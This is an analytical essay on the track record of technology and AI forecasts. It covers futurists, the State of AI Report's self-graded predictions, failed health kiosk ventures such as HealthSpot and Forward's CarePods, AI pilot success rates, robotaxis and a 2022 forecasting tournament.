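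Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list, which avoids cherry-picking, but none of them predicted well. Luu then added Yegge, Caplan and the Microsoft executives of the 1990s from memory, as people known to have done better. Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes, while inaccurate ones apply a few big ideas to everything. That fits what Tetlock found about political experts, but Luu's sample can't establish it because the accurate forecasters were picked for their remembered successes.

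Karnofsky also argues that modern forecasts about AI should beat Asimov's because people put far more work into them, state probabilities and train themselves in calibration. Luu replies that a probability helps only if it comes from understanding the subject. A long model whose answer depends mainly on one guessed input is no better than the guess but looks more certain.

Luu's rules are more useful for planning around AI adoption, because setting a training budget requires a level of use and a year, and a prediction that was only right in spirit includes neither. Luu does accept that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did clearly better than the professional futurists, even under a stricter count. Karnofsky is also right that being overconfident and having nothing useful to say are separate faults. Kahn and Wiener's fault was overconfidence, as they expected at least 90 correct predictions and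 got 45.

### Which methods did better

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a peer-reviewed paper, compared forecasts on nine attributes. It found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

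One of the four authors, Carie Mullins, had written a related report for the US defence department in 2012 while at the Tauri Group, a consultancy. According to New Space Economy's summary, *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the report found that forecasts that projected measured trends did better on timing than those that relied on opinion. Mullins also warned against forecasts without dates, metrics or testable events.

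This is the most direct evidence for trend extrapolation over informed impressions, though the comparison may not be like for like. People use quantitative methods where they have measurements, and those exist for technologies that have been around for a while and are improving steadily. Such technologies are probably easier to forecast by any method, so some of the advantage may come from the technologies rather than the method. Kahn and Wiener, for example, did well on computers without fitting any curves.

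The finding on time horizons has an apparent exception. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and a co-author assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy "quite high", though accuracy differed significantly between information technologies and other kinds. Kott explains on the defence website War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. A well-informed person in 1995 could therefore see much of the 2020 arsenal already in research or development. AI products have no such pipeline and can go from announcement to closure in a year, so accurate forecasts of military technology aren't much reason to trust a 25-year forecast of chatbot use.

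### Technology Review's breakthrough lists

*MIT Technology Review* has published an annual list of ten breakthrough technologies for about 25 years. Its editors forecast from examples when they choose the year's most promising developments. Because the lists are old and public, others can check them against what happened.

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (PLOS ONE, 2017), Funk compared the magazine's picks with later sales. Only four of the picks had sales above $10 billion. Funk also looked for technologies the magazine had left out, which few people who grade predictions do. He found eight with sales above $10 billion, including three above $100 billion and another above $50 billion, so the magazine had picked a third of the twelve big successes in his comparison.

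The omissions matter as much as the failed picks. A reader who follows such lists will prepare for some things that never arrive and be unprepared for some of the largest changes. Grading an author's predictions one by one doesn't count the omissions, which has presumably benefited Kahn, Asimov and Kurzweil.

Funk blames the magazine's assumption that scientific advances come first and products follow. He argues that a different model, which private companies use widely, explains the technologies that did reach $10 billion.

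Sales are a crude test of the picks, and the editors never agreed to it. A technique can change medicine or science without selling much, and any recent picks had little time to build a market. But "breakthrough" implies some consequences, so an editor who rejects sales as the measure should propose another.

Funk finds the same habit among consultants. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), he criticises the McKinsey Global Institute for extrapolating from the reported success of two AI companies, DeepMind and Nest Labs, to a 10% cut in the energy use of whole countries. He also cites a 2001 forecast by the US National Science Foundation that the nanotechnology market would reach $1 trillion by 2015. When he wrote, the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most promoted kinds of nanotechnology, was far below $5 billion. Other products may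 belong in the foundation's total, but they would have to be worth 200 times as much for the forecast to be right. Funk suggests asking whether a technology has one, ten or a hundred working installations, and looking at its customers and its suppliers' accounts.

In January 2026 the magazine published an opinion article about its own failed picks. The article came out of a course taught at MIT by Fábio Duarte and James Scott. According to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban planning department (DUSP), it discusses why some of the breakthroughs failed and how to "flip" them. Still, explaining selected failures is different from grading every pick, and explanations written afterward tend to sound convincing whether or not they would have helped anyone choose better beforehand.

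*Great Expectations*, an older column in MIT Technology Review, offers another defence, that old predictions are best used as a record of what people expected. Its example is gallium arsenide, a rival to silicon in computer chips. The material was expensive, and buyers expected chips to get cheaper every year. A careful look at costs would have steered developers toward uses that justified the higher price, such as the high-speed mobile phone chips where it ended up. This is a good use of old predictions, but it helps historians and inventors more than someone deciding this year whether to believe the current list.

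### The State of AI Report grades itself

The longest run of graded yearly predictions about AI comes from the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

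State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) deserves credit for publishing the misses, and it gives a reason for every grade. The forecasters grade their own predictions, though, and they invite readers to treat the partials with suspicion. Some of the hits also deserve scrutiny. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best result on an image recognition test with ten times fewer parameters. The report records a hit, although the model it cites scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about five times fewer parameters. Another hit was for a prediction that generative audio tools would attract more than 100,000 developers, but the evidence is that two companies each claim over a million users. Removing three such hits would lower the strict rate to 43%.

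The newest batch seems to have been graded more strictly. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. Counting each partial hit as half, the batch scores 45%, not far below the long-run figure, but only 20% were full hits, compared with 53% in earlier years.

The authors analyzed their 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 and found that they did best on industry, at 75%, and worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each. They scored 63% on research and 44% on hardware. They think they are better at predicting what builders of technology will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year. That is plausible, but the two worst categories have only four predictions each, so changing one partial to a hit would raise either score from 38% to 50%. Adding the 2025 predictions narrows the gap between industry and geopolitics to 68%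 against 43%.

The "Industry" predictions cover adoption, products and company behaviour, and only two are about adoption measured as a share. The first, from 2021, was that JAX, a programming framework for AI, would grow from 1% to 5% of new code repositories in a year. It stayed under 1%. The second, from 2025, was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, and none was known to have done so. The most accurate prediction about a technology's spread was a negative one, made in 2019, that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million.

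None of the 69 predictions came with a probability. If we treat each one as a certainty and count partially correct predictions as misses, there are 36 misses, and the Brier score is 36/69 = 0.52. Saying 50% every time would score better, at 0.25. Even if every partially correct prediction counted as a hit, the score would be 0.33.

This is harsh, because the authors never claimed to be certain, and they try to pick events that most people don't expect. Suppose an informed outsider had given each event a 20% chance. About 14 should then have happened, but 33 did. The outsider would have scored 0.33, while authors who said 48% each time would have scored 0.25. That is a real improvement on the outsider, but no better than a forecaster who always says 50%, who would also score 0.25.

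It's unclear whether 20% is a fair guess. The forecasters describe most of their predictions as events with a low base rate, and write that predicting "nothing unusual happens" would score well. But answering "no" to all 69 would have scored poorly, with 36 correct answers and a Brier score of 0.48. So either the forecasters are good at spotting unlikely events, or the events weren't as unlikely as they think. Some clearly weren't unlikely, since four of the correct predictions were that something would fail to happen or barely change, such as the one about self-driving cars and one that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position.

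Past technology predictions would be much easier to evaluate if they included probabilities. If an author makes ten predictions without probabilities and five come true, readers can calculate only a 50% hit rate. Another author might give 80% to five predictions, of which four come true, and 20% to the other five, of which one comes true. The hit rate is the same, but the Brier score is 0.16, and readers can see that the author knew which predictions were strong. Readers would also have known in advance how much to rely on each one.

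The forecasters could also ask a few outsiders for their own probabilities on the day of publication. That would take an afternoon and provide a baseline, which nobody has for the predictions of Asimov or of Kahn and Wiener. The nine open predictions for 2027 still have no probabilities. One of them reads, in full, "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence), which gives the graders no test to apply.

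### Right about what, wrong about when

Most of these scorings show that timing was the main weakness. The State of AI Report's review of its own misses lists "Timing, more than direction" first among the things they had in common. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also a miss after a year, but later came true.

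Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, found the same thing in an old book about MIT's Media Lab, a research centre known for its futuristic demonstrations. Much of what the book describes became ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of the people in it got rich, because they were a few years too early or too late and somebody else built the successful version. One reader's impression of one celebrated laboratory is weaker evidence than a count of correct and incorrect predictions, but it shows how much a few years can matter.

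Even forecasts meant to be cautious can be too optimistic. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. Each has a label such as "no earlier than" or "by" a given year. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, but in his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic". He attributes many bad forecasts to confusing the very different speeds of research, hype and large-scale deployment.

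Brooks's worst surprise was in the other direction. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote and 582 times by 2026, growing 38% a year for eight years. He had made no prediction about it, so it doesn't count against him, much as the technologies that *Technology Review* left out don't count against the magazine.

It can be hard to say when a prediction came true, even afterwards. Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look complete but depend on people whose work the companies don't disclose. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis encountered thousands of traffic lights that were out and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A prediction of driverless taxis by 2025 could therefore count as correct or not, depending on how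 strict the judge is.

Direction may also look easier to predict than timing because of how predictions are scored. A prediction with a date fails if the date passes before it comes true, while a prediction of direction can stay "not yet" forever, and Albright's scale had a grade for that. Forecasters also get direction wrong more often than it appears. Luu notes that Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) named several trends as important just as they were about to stop. The futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005.

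The evidence suggests that forecasters often predicted the technologies that did eventually spread but usually got the date wrong, most often by setting it too early. This doesn't help in deciding which of today's candidates will spread, because until a prediction comes true, nobody can tell whether it is early or wrong. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could in principle live indefinitely. In 2016 he gave the date as 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

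## What became of health kiosks and other showcased pilots

Companies have presented the walk-in health kiosk as the future of medicine several times since 2013, so there is now a record of how those launches turned out. A health kiosk can be an enclosed booth where a patient talks to a doctor by video, or a seat with a blood-pressure cuff near a supermarket pharmacy. The enclosed booths were more newsworthy, so trend forecasters were more likely to cite them.

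### HealthSpot

HealthSpot, a startup in Dublin, Ohio, showed its booth in January 2013 at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. Patients sat in an eight-by-five-foot box with a stethoscope, a thermometer and instruments for looking at skin and ears, and a doctor examined them over video. The chief executive, Steve Cashman, declared "We are healthcare reinvented" in a press invitation that MedCity News reprinted three years later. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *HealthSpot Files for Chapter 7* reports that the founders had predicted a billion-dollar breakout. The Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and the drugstore chain Rite Aid became partners.

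HealthSpot stopped operating at the end of 2015 and filed for liquidation in January 2016. It had built 191 kiosks but never deployed 137 of them, according to MedCity News' *HealthSpot to liquidate rather than reorganize* (2016). Its revenue over three years was $1.1 million, including $600,000 in 2015. The 2015 revenue averaged about $30 a day for each of the 54 deployed kiosks.

Estimates of how much the company raised range from $43 million to $48 million, and either figure is far more than its revenue. In *HealthSpot*, an analysis of the failure for a telehealth journal, the health care executive Rajeev Mudumba points out that patients had to book an appointment before using a booth, although nearby urgent care centres took people without one. He also suspects that the company spent too long proving that its equipment worked and too little time finding out who would pay for it. Cashman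 instead attributed the failure to customers not knowing about the product, according to Healthcare Dive.

Rite Aid had HealthSpot booths in 25 stores and bought the company's assets for $1.15 million, or about $6,000 per kiosk. In 2014 it had agreed to take more than 4,000 much simpler kiosks from higi, according to MobiHealthNews. A trend report on drugstore kiosks could have featured either deal, but the higi deal was about 160 times as large.

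### Forward's CarePods

On 15 November 2023 the primary care company Forward announced $100 million in new funding for the CarePod, an eight-foot cube with sensors and large screens, intended for malls, gyms and offices. Patients tested themselves, with no doctor or nurse present. The founder, Adrian Aoun, compared it to a self-driving car. In the Fortune article *Former Googler Adrian Aoun raises $100 million for walk-in AI healthcare pods*, Oreskovic (2023) wrote that this might be the tech industry's "most ambitious move into healthcare yet", but that what happened with real patients would be critical.

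Forward planned to install 3,200 pods within a year. It installed five and closed on 12 November 2024, as Business Insider's *Inside Forward's failed attempt to revolutionize the doctor's office with AI* (2024) reported. Just before the closure, Forward's website listed two.

Business Insider puts Forward's total funding at over $650 million, and *Forward Closes Up Shop After Well-Funded Push Into Primary Care*, from the urgent care journal JUCM, puts it at more than $600 million. Forward had raised most of this for a chain of ordinary clinics it had been running since 2017, so the total overstates what the kiosk experiment cost. The $100 million it raised to deploy the kiosks included debt. The equity part was "more than $50 million", according to Telecare Aware's *Primary care provider Forward introduces CarePod kiosks, raises $100 million for deployment*.

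Most of what is known about the failure comes from eleven former employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider. They may be unusually critical, as former employees of a failing company, but their accounts are specific. The first two pods cost more than $1 million each to make. Patients got stuck inside. They had to place a blood-drawing device on their own arms, and one former employee estimated that the draws failed well over half the time. Another employee heard patients compare the pod to *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. Landlords were reluctant to host the pods, which had to meet building codes and had no record of attracting customers. A planned launch in Chicago's Willis Tower never happened.

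Patients also had to pay for it themselves, from $99 a month, because Forward didn't accept insurance. At that price, about 840 people would have had to pay for a full year to cover the construction of a $1 million pod. Alan Ayers, an urgent care consultant, told JUCM that the pods were in suburban shopping areas, where people had other places to go, and offered less than an urgent care centre.

Forward's funding round would not have covered its plan to build 3,200 pods. At $1 million each, they would have cost $3.2 billion, or 32 times the round. Even if mass production had cut the cost by 90%, they would have cost more than three times the round. Readers in November 2023 didn't know what a pod cost, but they could have checked whether the planned pace was realistic. Pursuant Health, which makes simple kiosks for shops, had over 4,600 of them in late 2024 after 17 years, by Wicklund's account,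 or about 270 for each year. Forward proposed to install about 12 times that number in its first year, with a far more complicated machine.

Telecare Aware's editor did take the outside view. On hearing about the CarePod, the editor immediately thought of a HealthSpot booth they had tried in 2012. In an article whose headline included "will it work this time?", the editor raised maintenance, cleanliness and claustrophobia. The editor also thought the CarePod's technology was much more advanced, which was probably true but didn't help.

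### Booths in China and France

Ping An Good Doctor, a Chinese online health company, planned an even larger rollout. In November 2018 its chief executive, Wang Tao, told the South China Morning Post that it would open "hundreds of thousands" of unstaffed clinics in three years (Yang, *Ping An Good Doctor blazes trail in developing unstaffed, AI-assisted clinics*). Each was about the size of a telephone box. An AI system questioned the patient by text or voice, and an online human doctor reviewed the answers, made the diagnosis and prescribed, according to TechNode's *Ping An Good Doctor to roll out hundreds of thousands of AI-powered* (2018).

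In early 2019 Ping An Good Doctor had booths in eight provinces and cities and had signed contracts for nearly 1,000, according to Koh, in *Ping An Good Doctor launches commercial operation of One-minute Clinics in China*. On the trend site Trend Hunter, *Shanghai's 'Ping a Good Doctor' Has Serviced More Than 3 Million People* (von Niessen, 2019) presented the contracted booths as installed, describing an expansion to eight cities "with the addition of 1,000 units". *Virtual health clinics are expanding in China*, on the technology site nextpit, quoted a satisfied parent and asked readers whether this was the future of medicine.

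Even if Ping An had installed every contracted booth, it would have had about 0.5% of 200,000, the smallest number that "hundreds of thousands" can mean. According to The Bamboo Works, the company replaced Wang in May 2020 after marketing problems and failing to turn a profit, and then concentrated on corporate customers. Its staff fell from over 4,000 in 2020 to 1,753 at the end of 2023, according to Caixin Global's *China's Once Booming Online Healthcare Sector Sees Its Vital Signs Sink* (2024). Caixin describes similar trouble at rival companies that had no booths, so the booths were probably not the main cause of Ping An's trouble. The company still operates, and most patients reach it through a phone app.

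In France, H4D got further than HealthSpot with a similar booth. It had installed 150 to 200 of them, mainly for local authorities and employers, when it went into liquidation on 26 September 2024. Seine-et-Marne, a department east of Paris with few doctors, had bought about ten. Its vice-president said in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Déserts médicaux, la liquidation de la société pionnière H4D relance le débat* that nobody had ever questioned the company's seriousness. Three months before the liquidation, H4D had announced its first booth with AI for detecting melanoma. Someone collecting examples of AI adoption that June would have recorded an established company adding AI to a working product.

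Jean-Pascal Pierme, who advises French local authorities on telehealth, had no inside information, but told the same doctors' newspaper that private investors had kept H4D going for 15 years while it barely made money, and finally stopped. In *La faillite d'H4D, la fin d'un modèle*, he blames a model in which patients managed alone in a box with no link to the rest of their care. A doctors' union official put the price at €100,000 a booth. Public money didn't prevent the collapse either. In a written question to the government, *Fermeture des cabines de téléconsultation aggravant la désertification médicale*, the member of parliament Céline Thiébault-Martinez counts €1.6 million in tax credits from 2021 to 2023 and €2.4 million that the state investment bank put into a bond issue in December 2023, nine months before the liquidation.

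Many French patients have been willing to see a doctor through a kiosk. Medadom, founded in 2017, has more than 5,500 kiosks in French pharmacies and opticians' shops and has completed over 9 million consultations, according to Verdane's *Medadom*. Verdane has invested in the company and so has a reason to present it favorably, but a network that large would be hard to invent. A smaller rival, Tessan, had about 850 kiosks by 2023, and 750 of the sites were pharmacies, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Tessan, l'assaut des déserts*. After H4D closed, Medadom offered to take over in the towns H4D had left.

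### Survival rates

Forecasts that the booths would soon spread continued through the failures. *The Role of Health Kiosks*, by Maramba, Jones and colleagues, cites a prediction that telehealth kiosks would be widespread by 2023. In May 2022 the Canadian company UniDoc unveiled a new kiosk, and Wicklund (2022), in *Healthcare Organizations Are Taking Another Look at Telehealth Kiosks*, wrote that the telehealth kiosk "may be making a comeback". UniDoc made its first commercial shipment two and a half years later, in the week that Forward closed. Slawsky (March 2026) cited an estimate that the world market would grow nearly 20% a year from $315 million in 2023, which would take it to about $1.1 billion in 2030.

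OnMed is the main American company now trying the enclosed booth. A life-sized nurse practitioner appears on a 65-inch screen, and sponsors such as universities and governments pay for the visits. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OnMed expands standalone CareStations across charter school network*, OnMed's chief executive, Karthik Ganesh, would like a station in every US ZIP code, and the company has a pilot in 30 charter schools and contracts in seven states and Puerto Rico. In February 2026 OnMed said it had "deployed" in all eight places, but in another announcement that month it said the first five stations in Puerto Rico were still being installed. The number of states is a weak measure of adoption because a state may have only one station.

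| Company | Launch | Claim | Peak number | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSpot, US | 2013 | Healthcare "reinvented" | 54 in use, 191 built | Closed in December 2015 |
| Ping An Good Doctor, China | 2018 | Hundreds of thousands of booths in three years | Nearly 1,000 contracted | Company operates, number of booths unclear |
| Forward, US | 2023 | 3,200 pods in a year | 5 | Closed in November 2024 |
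| H4D, France | Founded 2008 | European leader in telemedicine | 150 to 200 | Liquidated in September 2024 |
| OnMed, US | In use by 2025 | A station in every ZIP code | Unclear | Operating |
| Medadom, France | Founded 2017 | Better access to care in underserved areas | Over 5,500 | Operating |
| Pursuant Health, US | Founded 2007 | Simple health checks in shops | Over 4,600 (2024) | Operating in late 2024 |

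The survival rate depends on which companies are counted. HealthSpot, Forward and H4D all closed, which gives 0 out of 3. Adding OnMed makes it 1 out of 4, or 25%. Medadom, whose kiosks also connect patients to doctors, raises it to 40%, and Pursuant, whose machines are simpler, raises it to 50% if Pursuant is still operating. Including Ping An would make it 4 of 7 if the test is whether the company survived, or 3 of 7 if the test is whether its booths did. Without Ping An, the rate would drop from 50% to 33% if OnMed failed next year.

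Counting kiosks instead of companies changes the answer again. Medadom and Pursuant together have about 10,100 kiosks, and the three companies that closed had between 209 and 259 in use, so about 98% of these kiosks belong to companies that survived. That figure helps show whether health kiosks exist in large numbers, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to install a new kiosk like the CarePod.

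For that decision, the closest matches are expensive enclosed booths from new companies, of which between none and one in four succeeded. The press coverage used to find these cases probably missed some small failures. Nobody in the table reached a launch target as large as Forward's or Ping An's on schedule, and that finding is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### How often AI pilots scale

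The best-known figure on AI pilots, that 95% of them fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a mid-2025 report by Project NANDA, a research group at MIT. The team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Its headline finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI.

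The number behind the headline is for custom or task-specific tools, such as software that handles a company's insurance claims. According to the team, 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had reached production. The 5% is therefore a share of all organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of those that did run one, a quarter reached production. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% of organisations ran a pilot and 40% implemented one, a success rate of 80%.

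The report also includes a result that is inconsistent with a 5% success rate for pilots. Tools that companies bought or built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools they built alone about 33%, so the overall rate must be between those two figures.

To count as a success, a tool had to have a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, but the evidence was what users or executives told the interviewers. The team looked for a return six months after the pilot, which is early for software that has to fit into existing systems. The sample was also small, and people who attend industry conferences aren't a random sample. If the 5% came from the 52 interviewed organisations, it represents about three of them, and even in a random sample that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 1% to 16%. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure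 for AI agents, and the report's remedy for failed pilots is AI that remembers and learns, so the team had some stake in finding that today's tools fall short.

The report still has some value, because its distinction between chatbots, which spread easily, and custom tools, which mostly don't, fits the wide but shallow use found in the larger surveys. But a forecaster who uses the 5% figure as a base rate for pilots is using the wrong denominator.

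In a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe, the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before production. The survey also found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The first figure suggests that a bit more than half of trials reach production, though executives may forget small trials that fizzled out, and systems that reach production may not have many users.

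The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports how far businesses surveyed in its district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six other states, had got with AI by May 2026. Of these businesses, 25% were testing or piloting AI without using it regularly, 34% said a small share of their employees used it regularly, and 11% hadn't adopted it at all. The remaining 30% presumably used it more widely. So of the 89% that had started, about 28% were still testing AI and 72% had moved beyond testing.

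The survey's 28% and 72% are shares of firms at one point in time, not failure or success rates for pilots. A firm testing AI in May may have adopted it or given up by December, and each firm may have run many pilots. If each pilot had a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, a firm that ran ten would have a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a firm that ran twenty would have a 64% chance. Most firms could therefore use AI regularly even if most pilots failed.

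The reasons for stalling are similar to those in the kiosk cases. Among the roughly one-third of firms with limited or no adoption, 38% cited a lack of skills, data or infrastructure, and 34% thought the tools weren't yet useful for their business. However, a restaurant operator told the St. Louis Fed that AI order-taking had removed the need for one drive-through job. McDonald's had ended its own test of that technology two years earlier. Both the launch and the failure of that famous pilot were poor guides to the technology.

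Until someone tracks a full list of pilots from launch, 25% to 55% seems a defensible range for the chance that a company's own pilot reaches production, with custom tools at the lower end. The chance that a publicised pilot leads to industry-wide use must be much lower.

### Robotaxis

Several former Forward employees told Business Insider that the CarePod felt "ahead of its time". People say this about many failed products, but it was true of driverless taxis.

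Early forecasts for self-driving cars were badly wrong. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

By 2020 informed opinion had turned cautious. MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future predicted in a brief that cars with no safety driver would take at least a decade to deploy over large areas, according to ITS Digest's *Widespread Autonomous Driving a Decade Away or More* (2020). Three months later Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (April 2025), the World Economic Forum still expected large-scale robotaxi services to be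 limited to "select global cities" for the next ten years.

Waymo gave 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it served six US metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's service reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. These are large numbers for a technology that many people had written off, but Waymo's weekly rides in February 2026 were equal to only about 0.15% of the roughly 270 million weekly trips, including deliveries, that Uber handled worldwide in late 2025. Waymo's weekly rides also grew more slowly over time, increasing 2.5-fold in the eight months to April 2025 and 1.6-fold in the next ten months.

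The sceptics' forecasts were much more accurate than the enthusiasts'. The MIT brief predicted that service would expand gradually, region by region, and it has. Its ten-year forecast runs until 2030, and "large areas" is vague enough that people could dispute the result even then. The World Economic Forum's forecast of "select" cities doesn't specify how many. Neither forecast quite predicted that nothing would happen for ten years, and anyone who read them that way was wrong.

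The robotaxi case shows how relying on base rates can mislead. In 2023 a forecaster could have pointed to a decade of missed dates and to the 2022 closure of Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed. General Motors would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. On that record the next robotaxi company looked likely to fail too. Waymo stood out because its own count of paid rides was rising quickly. A forecaster could have given that count more weight than either the missed dates or the videos of empty driver's seats.

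### What the pilots that scaled had in common

Wicklund concludes from Forward and HealthSpot that health kiosks should be small, quick and easy. Medadom and Pursuant fit that lesson, since their machines take up a corner of a shop. Waymo doesn't, because it runs one of the most complicated consumer products ever made. Simplicity helps when money is short, but Waymo's parent company could afford years of losses.

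Payment seems to matter more. Waymo's riders were already used to paying for taxis. French health insurance has reimbursed video consultations since 2018, so Medadom's patients usually pay little, and Pursuant's kiosks are free to use. Forward asked people to buy a monthly subscription for something they had never tried. H4D doesn't fit this pattern, since French insurance covered video consultations in its booths too. But its booths cost far more than a terminal on a pharmacy counter and often stood where few people passed.

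The pilots that scaled also had people nearby or on call to help when something went wrong. A pharmacist can help with a blood pressure cuff that won't tighten, and Waymo has remote staff. Forward's patients had to draw their own blood without help, and sometimes couldn't get out of the kiosk. Testing quickly reveals such problems, but only 27 of the 134 primary studies of health kiosks that Maramba and colleagues reviewed included a usability evaluation.

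Waymo also mostly expanded after people were using its existing service, whereas HealthSpot built 137 booths that it never placed, and Forward announced 3,200 pods when its first had been open for a few months. A large announced number is easy to mistake for evidence of demand.

Having famous backers did not distinguish the successes from the failures. Forward's investors included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-founders of DeepMind, and HealthSpot had the support of some of the best-known hospitals in America. News stories put these details near the top.

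These common features were identified in hindsight from about ten cases, and someone determined to find a different set probably could. A fairer test is to apply them to a pilot whose outcome nobody knows yet. Utah started one on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The company says this is a US first. The state had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

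Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The narrow task, the physician oversight and the requirement for good results before expansion make the pilot more like the kiosks in French pharmacies than the CarePod. But the stages test safety, and a safe product can still have too few customers. A forecaster could now estimate the probability that the pilot will pass its 500th patient by the end of 2027, and the probability that a second state will allow AI to write initial prescriptions by the end of 2028. The second probability should be lower because a legislature or regulator in another state would have to act, but it is the relevant one for judging whether AI prescribing will become normal medicine.

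## How forecasters did on AI since 2022

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI's progress since before ChatGPT came out, and enough of the questions have now resolved to score those predictions. The first large set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The tournament recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

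### The 2022 tournament

Three of the AI questions were about benchmark scores: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute published the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

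| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. An unbiased forecaster would give such results about 50% on average. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is unremarkable, but the superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU is a large miss. The four results aren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores, so this is closer to one big mistake than four separate ones.

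The two groups' Brier scores on the olympiad question are close (0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts). But a government might well prepare for the experts' 1-in-12 chance and ignore the superforecasters' 1-in-43 chance.

Forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on both subjects, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate. Across all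 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. Skill still mattered, since educated members of the public did only about as well as the participants' third percentile.

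The institute attributes this apparent success of base rates partly to the mix of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change will do well on a question about whether somebody will use a nuclear weapon and terribly on one about MMLU scores. A good average over 38 questions therefore doesn't show that either algorithm would have predicted AI's progress.

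The AI misses have two possible explanations. One is that base rates fail when a technology breaks with its past, so people who rely on them notice the change too late. Superforecasters, who rely on base rates more than most people do, missed by the most. The other explanation is that forecasters chose the wrong base rate and would have done well by projecting AI's own recent progress instead of the usual pace of technology.

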